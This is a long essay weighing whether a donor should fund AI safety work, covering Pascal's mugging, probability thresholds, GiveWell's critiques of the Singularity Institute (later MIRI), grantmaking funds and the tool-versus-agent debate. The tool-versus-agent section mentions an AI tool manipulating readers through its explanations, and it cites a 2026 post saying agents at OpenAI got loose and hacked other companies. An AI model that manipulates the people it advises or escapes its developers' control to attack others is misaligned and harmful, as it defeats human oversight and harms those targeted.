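I find the argument from trades hard to answer, and Barrett's reply doesn't remove the discomfort of refusing a trade. But the donor can learn very little from the argument about this donation. It covers every possible combination of chance and prize, including prizes whose value has 100 million digits. Even a committed fanatic has to estimate the chance and the prize before she gives money to anyone in particular.

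### "But if there's even a chance …"

Some supporters of the Singularity Institute conceded that its arguments might be weak and its staff less capable than one would like, but thought its goal was so important that it would be a good investment even with a tiny probability of success. Karnofsky (2012) kept hearing this argument and responded to it in a section of *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* headed "But if there's even a chance …". He called it a form of Pascal's mugging and said it was invalid.

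He added that the best-known people at the Institute agreed with him. Michael Vassar, its former president, and Yudkowsky had both rejected the argument in comments on his earlier post. Karnofsky understood them to think that people should support the Institute only if they thought it was a strong organisation with strong arguments. Yudkowsky later wrote that he would not take up a long-term project with only a 1 in 2,000 chance of success, and that if no project to reduce existential risk had a better chance than that, somebody ought to start one. His standard was far stricter than his supporters', but he applied it to the whole project and didn't expect each dollar to meet it.

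As in his 2010 debate with Beckstead, Karnofsky objected less to small probabilities than to unsupported ones. The computer scientist Nick Szabo gave a similar warning in 2012 about what he called "Pascal's scams", movements that ask people to worry about, or hope for, very improbable events with enormous consequences. He argued that when the evidence is poor, nobody can tell a chance of 1 in 1,000 from 1 in a billion, and a little new evidence could change the estimate drastically.

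Accepting fanaticism doesn't rescue the supporters' argument either. If any chance at all is enough, then it is enough for every cause that promises a large enough payoff. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* describes a man in a pub who wants Pascal's descendant to buy him a pint. He appeals to plausible facts about the long-term future, rather than to magic powers, and to the minute chance that everyday actions will affect it. A fanatic would have to compare the Institute with the pint, the mugger and every other such claim, and give to whichever had the largest expected value. In *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures*, Kent (2026) wants a lower limit on the probability and a search for rival hypotheses that might point the other way before anyone acts on an argument of this type. The supporters' appeal to "even a chance" includes neither.

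For a donor who counts only people now alive, ordinary expected value defeats the argument. A $1,000 gift to the nets saves a quarter of a life in expectation. With 8 billion lives at stake, giving the same amount to AI safety must have at least a 1 in 32 billion chance of preventing the catastrophe to do as much good. Her own estimate of 1 in 26 billion is just high enough, but an infinitesimal chance would be too low.

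If she also counts Bostrom's smallest estimate of 10^16 future lives, the minimum probability falls to 1 in 40 quadrillion, which is lower than the chance Pascal gave the mugger. Whether to accept fanaticism therefore matters mainly to donors who count future people. They can make a donation look worthwhile at almost any probability, so they have the most reason to ask where the probability came from.

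### Small chances that people act on

The extreme version of the argument fails, but not every small chance is a mugging. Jet engines fail about once in 400,000 flight hours, and airliners can land with one engine out, so an engine failure causes a fatal crash on far fewer than one flight in a million. Pilots still practise for engine failures, and passengers are glad they do. The asteroid searches in Kaas's example also guard against a risk of about one in a million per century.

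In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price generalises from such cases to the rule that the worse a possible disaster is, the more improbable it has to be before people can safely ignore it. Air travel has about one serious accident per 10 million flights, and Price takes this as a very rough upper limit on the risk people should accept from an AI that could destroy humanity. He thinks Pascal's mugging is a reasonable worry about his rule in general, but not when the rule is applied to AI, because the probabilities experts give for an AI disaster are nowhere near tiny.

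That is a good answer to a government or a scientific journal deciding whether to take the danger seriously. It doesn't answer the donor because, as Thornley's story about the coin illustrated, the danger can be large even if the chance that her money prevents it is tiny. She needs to see how that chance compares with the other small chances.

| Case or threshold | Chance |
|---|---|
| Buffon's threshold | 1 in 10,000 |
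| $1 billion for AI safety averts the catastrophe, on Greaves and MacAskill's cautious figures | 1 in 100,000 |
| Condorcet's threshold | 1 in 144,768 |
| A large asteroid hits Earth this century | 1 in a million |
| One vote decides a presidential election, in some swing states | 1 in 10 million |
| Tarsney's suggested point | 1 in 1 billion |
| $1,000 for AI safety averts the catastrophe, on the donor's corrected estimate | 1 in 26 billion |
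| The same gift, on the cautious figures | 1 in 100 billion |
| The mugger keeps his promise to Pascal | 1 in 10 quadrillion |

If the donor considers her gift alone, its chance of success falls below all three thresholds in the table, so she should ignore that chance, although Tarsney would allow her to give anyway. If she considers $1 billion of spending, the chance passes Condorcet's threshold and Tarsney's but falls just short of Buffon's. That assumes a danger of only 0.1 percent. If the danger is 5 percent, the chance rises to 1 in 2,000, well above all three. So whether she considers one gift or the whole effort matters more than which threshold she uses.

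### Applying the threshold to one gift

Judging each gift separately leads to strange results. Under Condorcet's threshold, a foundation could be justified in giving $1 billion, while a million people who gave $1,000 each to the same projects would all be making a mistake, even though the projects would be equally likely to succeed. A person who judged each vote separately would also have no reason to vote in a large election, at least if she used Buffon's threshold or Condorcet's.

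Kosonen uses the example of an asteroid on course for Earth. Suppose people have a million interceptors, each with an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of deflecting it. Someone who ignores chances below 1 in 10,000 would see no reason to launch any of them, but launching them all would have about a 99.995 percent chance of saving the world.

A possible repair is to judge a person's behaviour over a lifetime. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* takes this view of seatbelts, which Greaves and MacAskill had used to show that people sensibly act on tiny chances. The chance that a seatbelt will save your life on a particular trip is tiny, but an American's lifetime risk of dying in a road accident is about 1 in 100, and people wear seatbelts to reduce this larger risk. It doesn't follow that they should make sacrifices for any one-in-a-million chance of a huge benefit.

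This explains seatbelts well, but it makes the case for the donor's gift this year depend on how long she plans to keep giving, which seems odd. If she gives $1,000 a year for 40 years, and each gift is as effective as the first, her chance of preventing the catastrophe is about 1 in 660 million on her own estimate, which is above Tarsney's 1 in a billion. If she stops after 20 years, her chance is below it.

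### Applying the threshold to the whole effort

Kosonen prefers to ask whether everyone's contributions together have a non-negligible chance of success. The interceptors and the votes pass this test, and so does AI safety, unless the donor uses Buffon's threshold with the most cautious figures. The mugger still fails because, as with Thornley's stranger, handing over more wallets doesn't make his story any more likely to be true. Yudkowsky drew a similar distinction between a small share of a large effort and an effort that is hopeless from the start.

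A commenter on the summary of Kosonen's paper saw no good reason for the donor to use the collective probability. The commenter argued that a donor who cares only about results should compare the results of the options she has, and she can't choose what everyone else gives. Kosonen discusses two possible justifications for using the collective probability. The donor might follow whatever rule would work best if everyone followed it, or she might treat her own choice as evidence of what similar people will choose. Both are controversial, and many people who care only about results accept neither.

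The objection seems right to me, but it weakens the case for ignoring small probabilities more than the case for donating. A donor who maximises expected value doesn't need a collective probability. She multiplies her 1 in 26 billion chance by the number of lives at stake and compares the result with the lives the nets would save. Only someone who ignores small chances has to decide whether to look at the chance that her own gift matters or the chance that the whole effort succeeds. If she can't justify looking at the whole effort, she has to judge each gift alone, and by that test nobody would launch the interceptors.

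The whole-effort test also has a gap that matters for a small organisation, because the donor has to decide which effort her gift belongs to, and a charity can describe itself as part of any effort it likes. As with the arguments that bothered Karnofsky in 2010, a useless charity can pass the test as easily as an excellent one. Passing is a good reason not to dismiss the cause as a mugging. But when she compares this year's $1,000 with the nets, she still has to use the chance that this particular gift will make a difference, which is zero if the charity adds nothing to the field's work.

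## Judging the small organisation that asks for support

The donor's figure of about $3,300 per life applies to AI safety spending in general. A particular charity that asks her for $1,000 could do much better than that or achieve nothing. She started with invented figures in which the Singularity Institute had a hundredth of the field's money and so a hundredth of its chance of being decisive. This assumes that every group is equally good at turning money into safety, which is implausible because organisations differ in how well they use money.

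### When only one group is at work

Jaan Tallinn wrote in the *Tallinn-Evans $125,000 Singularity Challenge* that he backed the Institute because he had found no organisation on his side of the planet that took the problem as seriously. He therefore thought it was worth following across ten time zones.

Karnofsky rejected this kind of reason in his 2012 critique. If nobody else works on a problem, the first competent work on it may be worth a great deal, but that doesn't make the one existing group competent. He also suspected that people misjudge new groups because the organisations that come to mind are the ones that succeeded. For donors set on the cause, he suggested a donor-advised fund, an account at a public charity from which they could recommend grants later, when better groups appeared. He thought that openly withholding money would do more for the Institute's mission than donating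 to the Institute, because it would give the Institute a reason to improve.

Luke Muehlhauser, who had become the Institute's executive director in November 2011, disagreed. In *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute* (2012), he pointed out that the charity holding such an account has no duty to spend the money as the donor wishes. He also thought reforming the Institute would be easier than replacing it, since it already had donors, attention and staff. But he accepted that if somebody launched a more effective and equally flexible group, the Institute should probably close and try to send its supporters there.

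### The appeals of 2010 and 2011

The Tallinn-Evans appeal argued mainly from the size of the outcome. It defined optimal philanthropy as maximising "the future expected benefit to humanity per charitable dollar spent", and said that an intelligence explosion could change the world as much as human intelligence had. It also listed the Institute's activities, including more than a dozen presentations and a conference with over 600 attendees, but didn't estimate how much any of them lowered the risk.

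In the summer of 2011 about 20 backers offered to match another $125,000 in donations to the Institute. *The $125,000 Summer Singularity Challenge* (2011) quoted Peter Thiel, the co-founder of PayPal and a major donor, who said the key question was how much leverage an investor gets and called the Institute "a very leveraged kind of philanthropy". Leverage here means that an additional donation makes a large difference. Thiel's reasons were that talented people were working on the right problem on a very small budget. But a small budget gives a donor leverage only if lack of money is holding the work back.

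The appeal made a second claim about leverage, that the matching offer doubled donors' impact. This is true only if the backers would otherwise have kept their money and other donors would not have used up the match anyway. A donor on the 2010 thread had noticed the second condition. Suppose our donor thinks there is a 30 percent chance that her $500 releases another $500 that the Institute would not otherwise have received. Her gift is then worth $650 to the Institute in expectation, not $1,000.

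These appeals worked on some people. One donor gave the whole current balance of a bank account both times, $2,700 and then $5,100, though he had other savings. But when the Institute called a rationality training camp "wildly successful" in its summer appeal, a commenter asked what evidence there was apart from the Institute's word and a few participants' reports, how anyone would know if the camp had failed, and whether its leaders would admit it. Another commenter donated despite objecting to the artificial urgency of "Now is your chance".

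### What the Institute told GiveWell

Between the two appeals, in February 2011, Karnofsky interviewed Jasen Murray, who ran the Institute's fellowship programme, and some of his colleagues. They said the Institute spent around $500,000 a year and had received $500,000 to $700,000 in the past year, including $250,000 from Thiel, so it was already covering its costs.

Karnofsky asked whether substantially more money would lead to substantially more work. This is the question of *room for more funding*, or how much more money an organisation could use well. The staff answered that they had no immediate plans for more money. They could imagine spending it on better premises, or keeping a reserve for conferences and promising recruits. Michael Vassar wanted to bring experts together to make sense of confusing research on subjects such as nutrition, but that project might not belong to the Institute.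 A team to build a safe AI could one day cost several million dollars a year, once the groundwork and the right people were in place.

At that point, an extra $1,000 would mostly have gone into a reserve. That has some value, but far less than the eight lives per dollar that Anna Salamon had given for work on the problem in general. Months later, the organisation sought up to $250,000 in its summer appeal, including the match, for research and the next Singularity Summit. According to the interview, the Summit already made a small profit. The staff had said their plans might change, but the organisation listed the coming year's plans in the appeal without saying which of them depended on the money.

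As in 2010, Karnofsky took the danger seriously. But he doubted that the Institute had the right team or approach, and since he knew little about AI, he gave more weight to people who knew more. Most of them seemed to ignore the Institute's arguments or share his doubts. The Institute's staff told him that Tallinn had spent several days around the San Francisco Bay Area looking for a good rebuttal to those arguments and had found none. Karnofsky hadn't known this, and said that talking to Tallinn might change his mind.

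Karnofsky also wanted to see achievements that many people attempt and few manage, such as patents, publications or successful products. The staff were trying to publish more, but they worried that useful discoveries about AI would help somebody else build an unsafe machine first. He suggested harmless by-products such as speech recognition or translation software. Translation turned out to be a poor example, because the design behind today's language models came out of translation research in 2017. A group that works on a dangerous technology may have a real reason for not showing what it can do, but a donor still can't give it credit for abilities she can't see.

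### The critique of 2012 and the reply

GiveWell's usual charities repeat things that have worked before, so a donor can look at the results. The Institute was attempting something new, so any donation was largely a bet on its staff. Karnofsky therefore judged the organisation itself, using only public information. Muehlhauser read a draft and agreed that his complaints were either correct or ones the Institute had not answered clearly in writing.

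Karnofsky's first complaint was about the quality of the Institute's arguments. He had read a very large share of what it had published and found no clear answer to his three main objections. The first was that a theory of safe AI that nobody could test would probably contain a fatal mistake. The second was that AI might work as a tool, like Google Maps, which suggests routes and leaves the driving to people. The third was that the Institute's idea of safe AI would probably end up irrelevant. He put the chance of this at over 90 percent and compared some of the Institute's work to designing Facebook before the internet was in use. He also thought its approach might increase the danger. Since persuading people was one of the Institute's main aims, he took the missing answers as evidence against its competence.

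Muehlhauser conceded that the arguments were often vague, and quoted a writer who had tried to summarise one of Yudkowsky's debates and ended up with very little. But he denied that the Institute's silence about tools proved much, because almost every expert had a different solution that seemed obvious to them, and a small staff couldn't reply to them all. In response to the worry about irrelevance, he said the Institute wanted to recruit people who could judge which research would stay useful as AI developed, rather than pursue one theory blindly. This makes the plan less fragile but harder to judge, because the donor would be paying for experts who would decide later what to do.

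Outside endorsement was another weak point. Karnofsky knew of no public statement in which Thiel or the inventor Ray Kurzweil, the two supporters people usually mentioned, agreed with the Institute's specific views, and from their talks he thought they disagreed. Thiel seemed to want faster innovation in general, while Kurzweil thought safety depended on transparency and strong institutions. Muehlhauser mostly accepted this complaint and said the Institute had not tried very hard to get endorsements. He was prouder that the leading AI textbook spent several pages on the risk and discussed Yudkowsky's work. The textbook is probably better evidence than Thiel's money, since specialists had to decide which ideas deserved the space.

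Karnofsky also thought the Institute avoided feedback loops, meaning regular tests of whether it was doing well. Its goals were either very basic, such as designing a new website, or very vague, such as publishing more papers. He also saw no compelling evidence for its staff's apparent belief that they were unusually rational. Muehlhauser agreed that tests were valuable where possible, but he thought commercial products would be a distraction, and nobody can quickly check a forecast about the next 30 years. He argued that rationality only weakly predicts success, but admitted that the staff, himself included, had often overestimated their own rationality, and that the leaders had been "pretty irrational about organizational development". He also mentioned that the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, worked on similar long-term questions and had plenty of peer-reviewed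 papers and some major awards. That rather weakens his defence, because it shows that a group in this field could get outside checks on its work.

Another concern was whether the Institute's activities fit its goals. It wanted to develop a theory of safe AI, or the AI itself, but its core staff seemed to spend more time on forum posts, rationality training and popular books. Muehlhauser answered that a research team needs a few million dollars a year and some very good mathematicians who care about the problem, and that the Institute had to build a movement first because until very recently it had neither. This order of work is reasonable if someone tracks how many such mathematicians the movement brings in, since otherwise a charity can describe almost any popular activity as building a movement.

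Finally, two former employees had stolen $118,803 from the Institute, equal to 22 percent of its $541,080 budget for 2009, the year to which Karnofsky dated the theft. The loss itself is fairly minor. Losing that share every year would raise a charity's cost per life saved by only 28 percent, and estimates in this field differ by much larger factors. The theft matters more as evidence about how carefully the Institute hired people and watched its money. Karnofsky also had not seen a satisfactory public explanation. Muehlhauser replied that the Institute had won court judgments for the full amount and had so far recovered several thousand dollars. He said it had also merged its bank accounts, which at least three staff members and the treasurer now checked regularly.

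### What changed, and whether it needed money

In a comment under Karnofsky's post, Muehlhauser listed the changes since September 2011. The Institute now had a strategic plan, a working donor database, monthly progress reports and records of what its larger projects cost. It was finally following its accountant's advice. It expected to publish more peer-reviewed papers in 2012 than in all earlier years together. He described this as only "finally reaching a 'basic' level of organizational function".

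Yudkowsky commented that none of this could have happened without more funding than in previous years. Muehlhauser publicly disagreed, saying that most of the changes had cost very little. He had written the list of research problems himself in 16 hours, and much of the rest came straight from a *For Dummies* guide to running a nonprofit. When he phoned the Institute's advisers, most said that nobody there had ever asked for their advice. Another commenter, who had seen charities in the Wikimedia movement take years to learn the same lessons, thought the Institute had been quite normal.

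Muehlhauser also wrote that when he arrived as an intern in April 2011, he felt uncomfortable suggesting that people donate because of what he saw inside the organisation. Others there felt the same way. The summer appeal came out about three months later and contained no hint of these doubts. By 2012 he was happy to ask for money. His candour counts in the Institute's favour, and Karnofsky took it that way. But although better bookkeeping and more papers show that a charity can carry out its plans, they don't show that those plans will make AI safer.

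### How funders choose now

Few funders today have the time to read nearly everything a small charity has written. In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, Hazell (2026) guesses that there are 30 to 60 AI safety grantmakers worldwide, and that together they direct hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Coefficient Giving says in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that most of the money philanthropists hope to spend is held up because so few people can find and vet groups.

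Some funders have a formal procedure for judging applications. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project received more than 800 in its first round, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Its staff judged every application for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and team ability, and shortlisted 101. They helped the shortlisted applicants improve their plans and budgets, and then outside experts and a moderation board assessed the full proposals. The project funded 60, less than 8 percent of all applications.

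The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which distributes Tallinn's money, depends more on individual judgement. It expected to give out $20 million to $40 million in 2026. Each recommender draws a curve for each applicant showing how much good further money would do at every level of funding, and software calculates the grants from the curves. The curves express room for more funding precisely, but each one is a recommender's estimate. *SFF is very suboptimal*, written by a recommender, describes a colleague whose curves showed no benefit from giving any applicant more than $1.7 million. The colleague changed some of them after an objection.

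The organisers expected recommenders to spend 30 hours on about 200 applications, or nine minutes each. The recommender who complained worked for much longer and still read no application in full. The fund's staff replied that recommenders divided up the work and had to form opinions on only 50, which would allow 36 minutes each if they did nothing else. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz served in the same round and had helped to back the Institute's match in 2011. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026), he was more positive about the process overall but thought it was clearly breaking down under the number of applications.

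Lightcone Commons, a platform that opened in July 2026, uses a similar method but lets evaluators stick to subjects they know. Its founder, Habryka (2026), warns in *Lightcone Commons* that applicants have every reason to sell themselves aggressively and that it is often very hard to tell how much more money a group could use. On the form, applicants describe what they are working on, what they would do with funding and who is involved, and give some practical details. Evaluators earn 2 percent of the money that follows their advice, so they have a reason to be persuasive as well as right. The evaluators include Yudkowsky and the current president of his institute.

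### What a young group can show

A group that is six months old can't show that it has made AI safer. According to *Our grantmaking process*, the ARM Fund looks for a track record and a clear "theory of change", an account of how the work would lead to lower risk. A new group can write a theory of change quickly, but for a track record it has to rely on its members' earlier work or on a small pilot.

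Funders who lack evidence often rely on the opinion of someone they trust. FAR.AI, a research organisation that also makes grants, says in *Grantmaking* that it can consider only researchers whom established experts have nominated, because it lacks the capacity to assess more. Nominations are quick, and an expert who has worked with someone knows things that a funder can't learn from a form. But they also favour people who already know the right experts. Karnofsky's worry about the Institute applies too, because a respected person may like a researcher without having checked the plan.

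Money from other funders is weaker evidence than it looks. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) estimates that one early grant earned roughly a tenfold "impact ROI", because the organisation later raised about $20 million. The later investors may have checked the work carefully, but they may also have followed the earlier ones or expected a profit. A large investment shows that the group persuaded people, but a company can grow very fast without lowering the risk.

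Outsiders sometimes can't learn whether a group needs money. *We're building grantmaking.ai*, which announces a public database of projects, says that nobody can tell from outside whether a project is fully funded or needs $30,000 to survive another quarter. A young group can fix this by publishing its bank balance, monthly costs and other funding applications. This costs nothing, and few other kinds of evidence are as easy to provide.

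### A new fund without a record

A donor who doesn't want to assess small groups herself can give to a fund that does it for her, but then she has to judge the fund. For years the usual choice was the Long-Term Future Fund, which its managers closed in August 2026. It had made more than 820 grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million in total, an average of about $43,000.

Caleb Parikh, who led the fund, gives several reasons for closing it in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026). Many other funders had entered the field, and the managers had other work that seemed more valuable. The grants he liked best were often legally awkward for the charity that housed the fund. He also doubted that full-time grantmakers stay close enough to real research and organisations to recognise good ideas that others overlook. About $2.8 million of the remaining money would go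 to existing applicants and similar projects, partly through Lightcone Commons. Another $0.9 million would help start a successor, the Transformative AI Fund.

Parikh didn't hand over the old name because he thought the fund's record mostly reflected the judgement of particular people. A new team with the same name would have started with a reputation it had not earned. Giving What We Can, which assesses charity evaluators for donors, took the same view and says in *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* (2026) that it won't rely on its assessment of the old fund to judge the new one. It plans to evaluate the Transformative AI Fund in early 2027 and until then lists it without recommending it. It had hoped to assess several funds in 2026, but only one of the eight evaluators it approached was ready, and that one works on nuclear weapons.

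The new fund's appeal uses expected value more carefully than the Institute's 2010 appeal did, because it includes a claim about what the next dollar will do and the earlier one didn't. In *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, Lundin (2026) argues that a lot of money will soon reach the field and that too few organisations exist to use it. A first grant of $25,000 can decide whether a pilot project happens, and many large funders don't make grants that small. He expects most grants to return little or nothing and an occasional "home run" to make up for the rest.

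But home runs are hard to check. Suppose one grant in 20 is a home run. The fund's seed money, about $1 million, would pay for around 20 grants of the old fund's average size, and the chance that none of them is a home run is 0.95^20, or 36 percent. So a first year without one would be very weak evidence against the fund, as its managers could truthfully point out. With 820 grants, having none would be damning. Lundin promises quarterly reports, the first of them before the end of 2026, and asks donors to judge the fund by those and not by the announcement. Early on, the most useful facts in them will be modest ones, such as how many grantees did what they said they would do.

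EA Funds' donor page, *Transformative AI Fund*, tells people who doubt that AI will be transformative or pose significant risks that they should probably give elsewhere. The old argument for the Institute was aimed at those people. The advice may be too modest, since someone who puts the danger at 5 percent is in one sense a doubter but could still value the work. It does at least avoid using the size of the stakes to discourage her from asking whether the fund is any good.

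### A checklist

The donor can put the same five questions to a research group or a fund. The order matters because a good answer to a later question can't make up for a missing answer to an earlier one. For example, a charity's urgent need for $30,000 doesn't make up for the lack of a sensible plan for the money.

1. What will the group do? She should look for a particular piece of work, with a date and a budget. "Publish three chapters in an academic book", from the Institute's plans for 2011, is specific enough, though it lacks a cost. "Ensure that AI goes well" is not.
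2. Why might it work? The group should be able to describe each step from its work to a lower risk, including who would use the results and why they would bother. If the plan is to hire clever people who will decide later, she is betting on the people and should look at what they have done before.
3. Who has checked the reasoning? The best checker knows the subject, has read the plan and doesn't depend on the group for money or friendship, which is a lot to ask in so small a field. Written objections, with the group's replies, are better than a famous name. A donation from a rich supporter doesn't count unless the supporter has explained what they agree with.
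4. What would show failure? The group should name a result and a date before she gives, so that nobody can redefine success afterwards. For a fund that expects most of its grants to fail, she can ask what share of its grantees should have finished their projects after a year.
5. What does the next dollar buy? She should ask what the group would cancel or postpone if her $1,000 never came. If the answer is nothing, the money will go into a reserve, as it probably would have at the Institute in early 2011. If a larger funder would have filled the gap, her gift really pays for whatever that funder does with the money it saves.

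## Checking whether the work could do harm: the record of the Singularity Institute

A group can have good answers to all five questions and still leave the world worse off. Work powerful enough to lower the chance of a catastrophe can probably raise it too, and higher stakes increase the expected harm as much as the expected benefit. The donor's estimates so far have left this out, because they assumed that the worst a charity can do is waste her money.

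Suppose a project has a 1 percent chance of averting a catastrophe that would kill 8 billion people. In expectation, it would save 80 million lives. If it also has a 0.9 percent chance of causing such a catastrophe when none would otherwise have happened, the expected loss is 72 million lives. The net gain is then 8 million lives, a tenth of the original figure. If the donor's gift lost the same proportion of its value, her cost per life saved would rise from $3,300 to $33,000, about eight times the cost of saving a life with bednets.

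The remainder is also much less certain than either probability. If each probability could be a tenth higher or lower, the net effect could be anything from a benefit of 0.29 percentage points to a harm of 0.09. A small error in either estimate can therefore make a harmful project look beneficial.

### Defusing a bomb

In May 2011 Karnofsky discussed the Institute by phone with Jaan Tallinn and Dario Amodei. *Phone conversation, 5/10/11* (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011) contains an edited transcript and the emails that followed. Tallinn put the chance that humanity would die in an AI disaster in double digits. He said this gave him the mindset of someone with a terminal disease, who looks for a cure even if it may be too early to find one. He also compared the work to trying to defuse a bomb.

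Amodei thought this assumed too much. There might be no bomb, or it might look very different from what they imagined, and the actions they associated with defusing it might be the ones most likely to set it off. In Karnofsky's version, nobody present knew anything about bombs, and a bomb squad might or might not be on its way. He argued that people who know that little can't prepare anything useful for the squad, so they should put their energy into something else.

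Tallinn answered that intelligence had already transformed the planet once, so the burden of proof fell on people who said the Institute's work could not be useful. He thought everyone should do everything they could. That is a fair reply to Karnofsky, who feared the work was pointless, but a poor one to Amodei. A dying patient should try everything only if none of the treatments can kill him sooner. If the danger is 20 percent, an action can lower it by at most 20 points but raise it by as much as 80.

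### Tools and agents

Karnofsky had a more specific idea of how the Institute could make things worse. The Institute hoped to learn how to build a "Friendly" AI, a machine that would reshape the world in ways people would want. The designers would give the machine a *utility function*, a formula that scores how good each possible outcome is, and it would act to get the highest score. In his 2012 critique, Karnofsky imagined that the designers had finished and that 100 of the world's most able people had checked their argument and found no flaw. He still put the chance of a catastrophe above 90 percent once the designers switched the machine on.

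He gave the example of cryptography, where researchers still find mistakes in security proofs after decades of practice. The designers of a Friendly AI, who would have no chance to experiment first, could make similar mistakes in the formula. They could also write down exactly the values they intended and then discover that these were terrible, or give the machine a picture of the world that failed only after it had changed a great deal.

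Karnofsky preferred what he called a *tool*, which he sketched in a few lines of code in the 2011 emails. The program goes through the possible actions, predicts the result of each, scores the results against what the user wants and displays the best one. An *agent* makes the same calculation and then carries out the action. Karnofsky thought a superintelligent tool would be far safer than an agent, and that the Institute was increasing the danger by encouraging people to think about agents.

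Whether he was right depends on what people would have built otherwise. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent built without the Institute's theory is certain to cause a catastrophe, an agent built with it has a 92 percent chance of causing one, and a tool has a 20 percent chance. A team that was going to build an agent anyway lowers the risk by 8 percentage points if it uses the theory. A team that would have built a tool, but builds an agent because the theory makes it feel safe enough, raises the risk by 72 points, which cancels the reduction from nine teams of the first kind.

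Tallinn replied that anyone could turn a tool into an agent by adding a short program that repeatedly queries it for the best action and carries that out. He imagined such a program querying the tool for the data to send over the internet to remove the oxygen from the atmosphere. He also expected rival groups to be under enormous pressure not to let their machines sit idle waiting for a human. Karnofsky agreed about the pressure but didn't think it mattered much, because the first reckless owner of such a tool could probably use it to take over the world. Such an owner would have no interest in the Institute's research.

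Yudkowsky's reply, later in 2012, was mostly about how the tool would explain itself. A chess program can recommend moving a pawn, but the full reason for the move is a search through billions of positions. A superintelligent tool might recommend a DNA sequence that cures cancer, and no human could check that the resulting protein would fold as promised. If the designers tell the machine to choose explanations by their effect on the reader's beliefs, they give it a reason to manipulate the reader. He concluded that a safe tool would need mostly the same research, and the same researchers, as a safe agent. He also denied that the Institute had overlooked something obvious. Good, Vinge and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky hadn't proposed tools as the answer, and plenty of ordinary software, such as the programs that adjust a car's fuel mix, acts without asking anyone.

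Each side has turned out partly right. The first popular chatbots mostly answered questions and left people to act on the answers. But companies soon did roughly what Tallinn had predicted, and in 2025 programmers began handing hours of work to agents such as Claude Code. According to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026), a post marking a year since the book of that name, agents at OpenAI got loose in May 2026 and were hacking other companies by July.

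But developers build these agents by training them on enormous amounts of data, not by writing down a utility function, and they don't fully understand the result. The Institute and Karnofsky had both prepared for a machine that people would design. In 2011 Karnofsky doubted that a program could learn general intelligence by trial and error. His worry about a Friendly agent was never tested, because the Institute never came near building one.

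### Cluelessness

Some philosophers think this kind of doubt applies to nearly everything people do, because we can't tell whether the long-run effects of an act are good or bad on balance. This position is called *cluelessness*. Often the doubt doesn't affect what someone should do. If the donor takes a different route to work, she may change who meets whom and therefore who is alive in a century, but she has no more reason to expect good from this than harm, so the possibilities cancel. The decision is difficult when she has serious reasons to expect good, serious reasons to expect harm, and no way to weigh them.

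Even bednets may be among these. MIRI's *Existential Risk Strategy Conversation with Holden Karnofsky* (2014) summarises a discussion in which Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser worried about economic growth, a usual benefit of ordinary charity. They reasoned that research that makes AI more powerful is easier to divide among many people and funders than research that makes it safe, so growth might help the first more than the second and bring on a catastrophe. They were far less sure of the direction of this effect than of their main views about AI. Karnofsky answered that people have been very bad at foreseeing where everything is going, but very good at improving the world by simply doing good things.

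A defender of cluelessness can point out that this sort of doubt differs from a tie. If two options are exactly equal, a small bonus for one should decide between them. But suppose the donor thinks a $1,000 gift to AI safety could reasonably be worth anything from 0.3 lives saved to 0.3 lives lost, and has no grounds for choosing a figure within that range. A guaranteed extra benefit worth 0.01 lives would move the range to between 0.31 saved and 0.29 lost, and she still couldn't say whether the gift is good. If the long-run effects are like this, she can't decide whether to give by calculating expected value.

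Richard Yetter Chappell thinks people know more than that. He would find it very surprising if a nuclear war turned out to be good for the distant future, or if better education turned out to be bad for it. He adds that a donor who gives some credence to cluelessness, and the rest to a view on which good acts tend to have good long-run effects, should act on the second view, because cluelessness doesn't favor any option.

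This works if "clueless" means an expected value of zero. If she gives 90 percent credence to zero and 10 percent to a gain of 0.3 lives, she should expect a gain of 0.03 lives. But it fails if "clueless" means a range, as one of Chappell's critics pointed out. Ninety percent of the original range plus 10 percent of 0.3 runs from 0.24 lives lost to 0.3 saved, which still includes both harm and help. The first half of Chappell's reply helps her more, because evidence about the direction of particular effects can narrow the range, and the Institute has been at work long enough to provide some.

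### The grants

In 2013 the Institute became MIRI and moved from publicising the problem to doing mathematical research on it. Its main programme, Agent Foundations, studied how an ideal reasoner should work. One topic was how to give sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too long to prove.

Three years later Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), where Karnofsky was by then executive director, evaluated this research. MIRI chose five results from the previous year and a half. Four technical advisers, including Amodei and Paul Christiano, reviewed the work with the help of eight outside academics, and one programme officer spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda. Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. The advisers strongly agreed that the research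 was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the method behind today's AI, led to transformative systems within 20 years. MIRI had predicted that, whether or not it had made progress, the reviewers would probably be unimpressed unless they had much more time to discuss the work.

The foundation gave MIRI $500,000 anyway, a third of the $1.5 million a year it had considered. It wasn't confident in its verdict, since few people were qualified to judge, and Christiano, who had thought about the subject longest, was the most favourable. The foundation also wanted to recognise MIRI's work on the "value alignment problem", the difficulty of getting a machine to pursue what people actually want, which MIRI had written about in depth as early as 2001. To renew the grant in two years' time, the foundation said it would need to see a clearer case for the research, impressive results from a newer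 programme on machine learning, or some other new benefit.

The renewal came early, and the later grants were much larger.

| Grant | Amount | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|
| 2016, one year | $500,000 | Doubts about the research, but credit for past influence and possible future value |
| 2017, three years | $3,750,000 | A very positive review of one result by an outstanding machine-learning researcher |
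| 2019, two years | $2,652,500 | Much the same pros and cons as before |
| 2020, two years | $7,703,750 | Much the same pros and cons, with a committee's combined judgement setting the amount |

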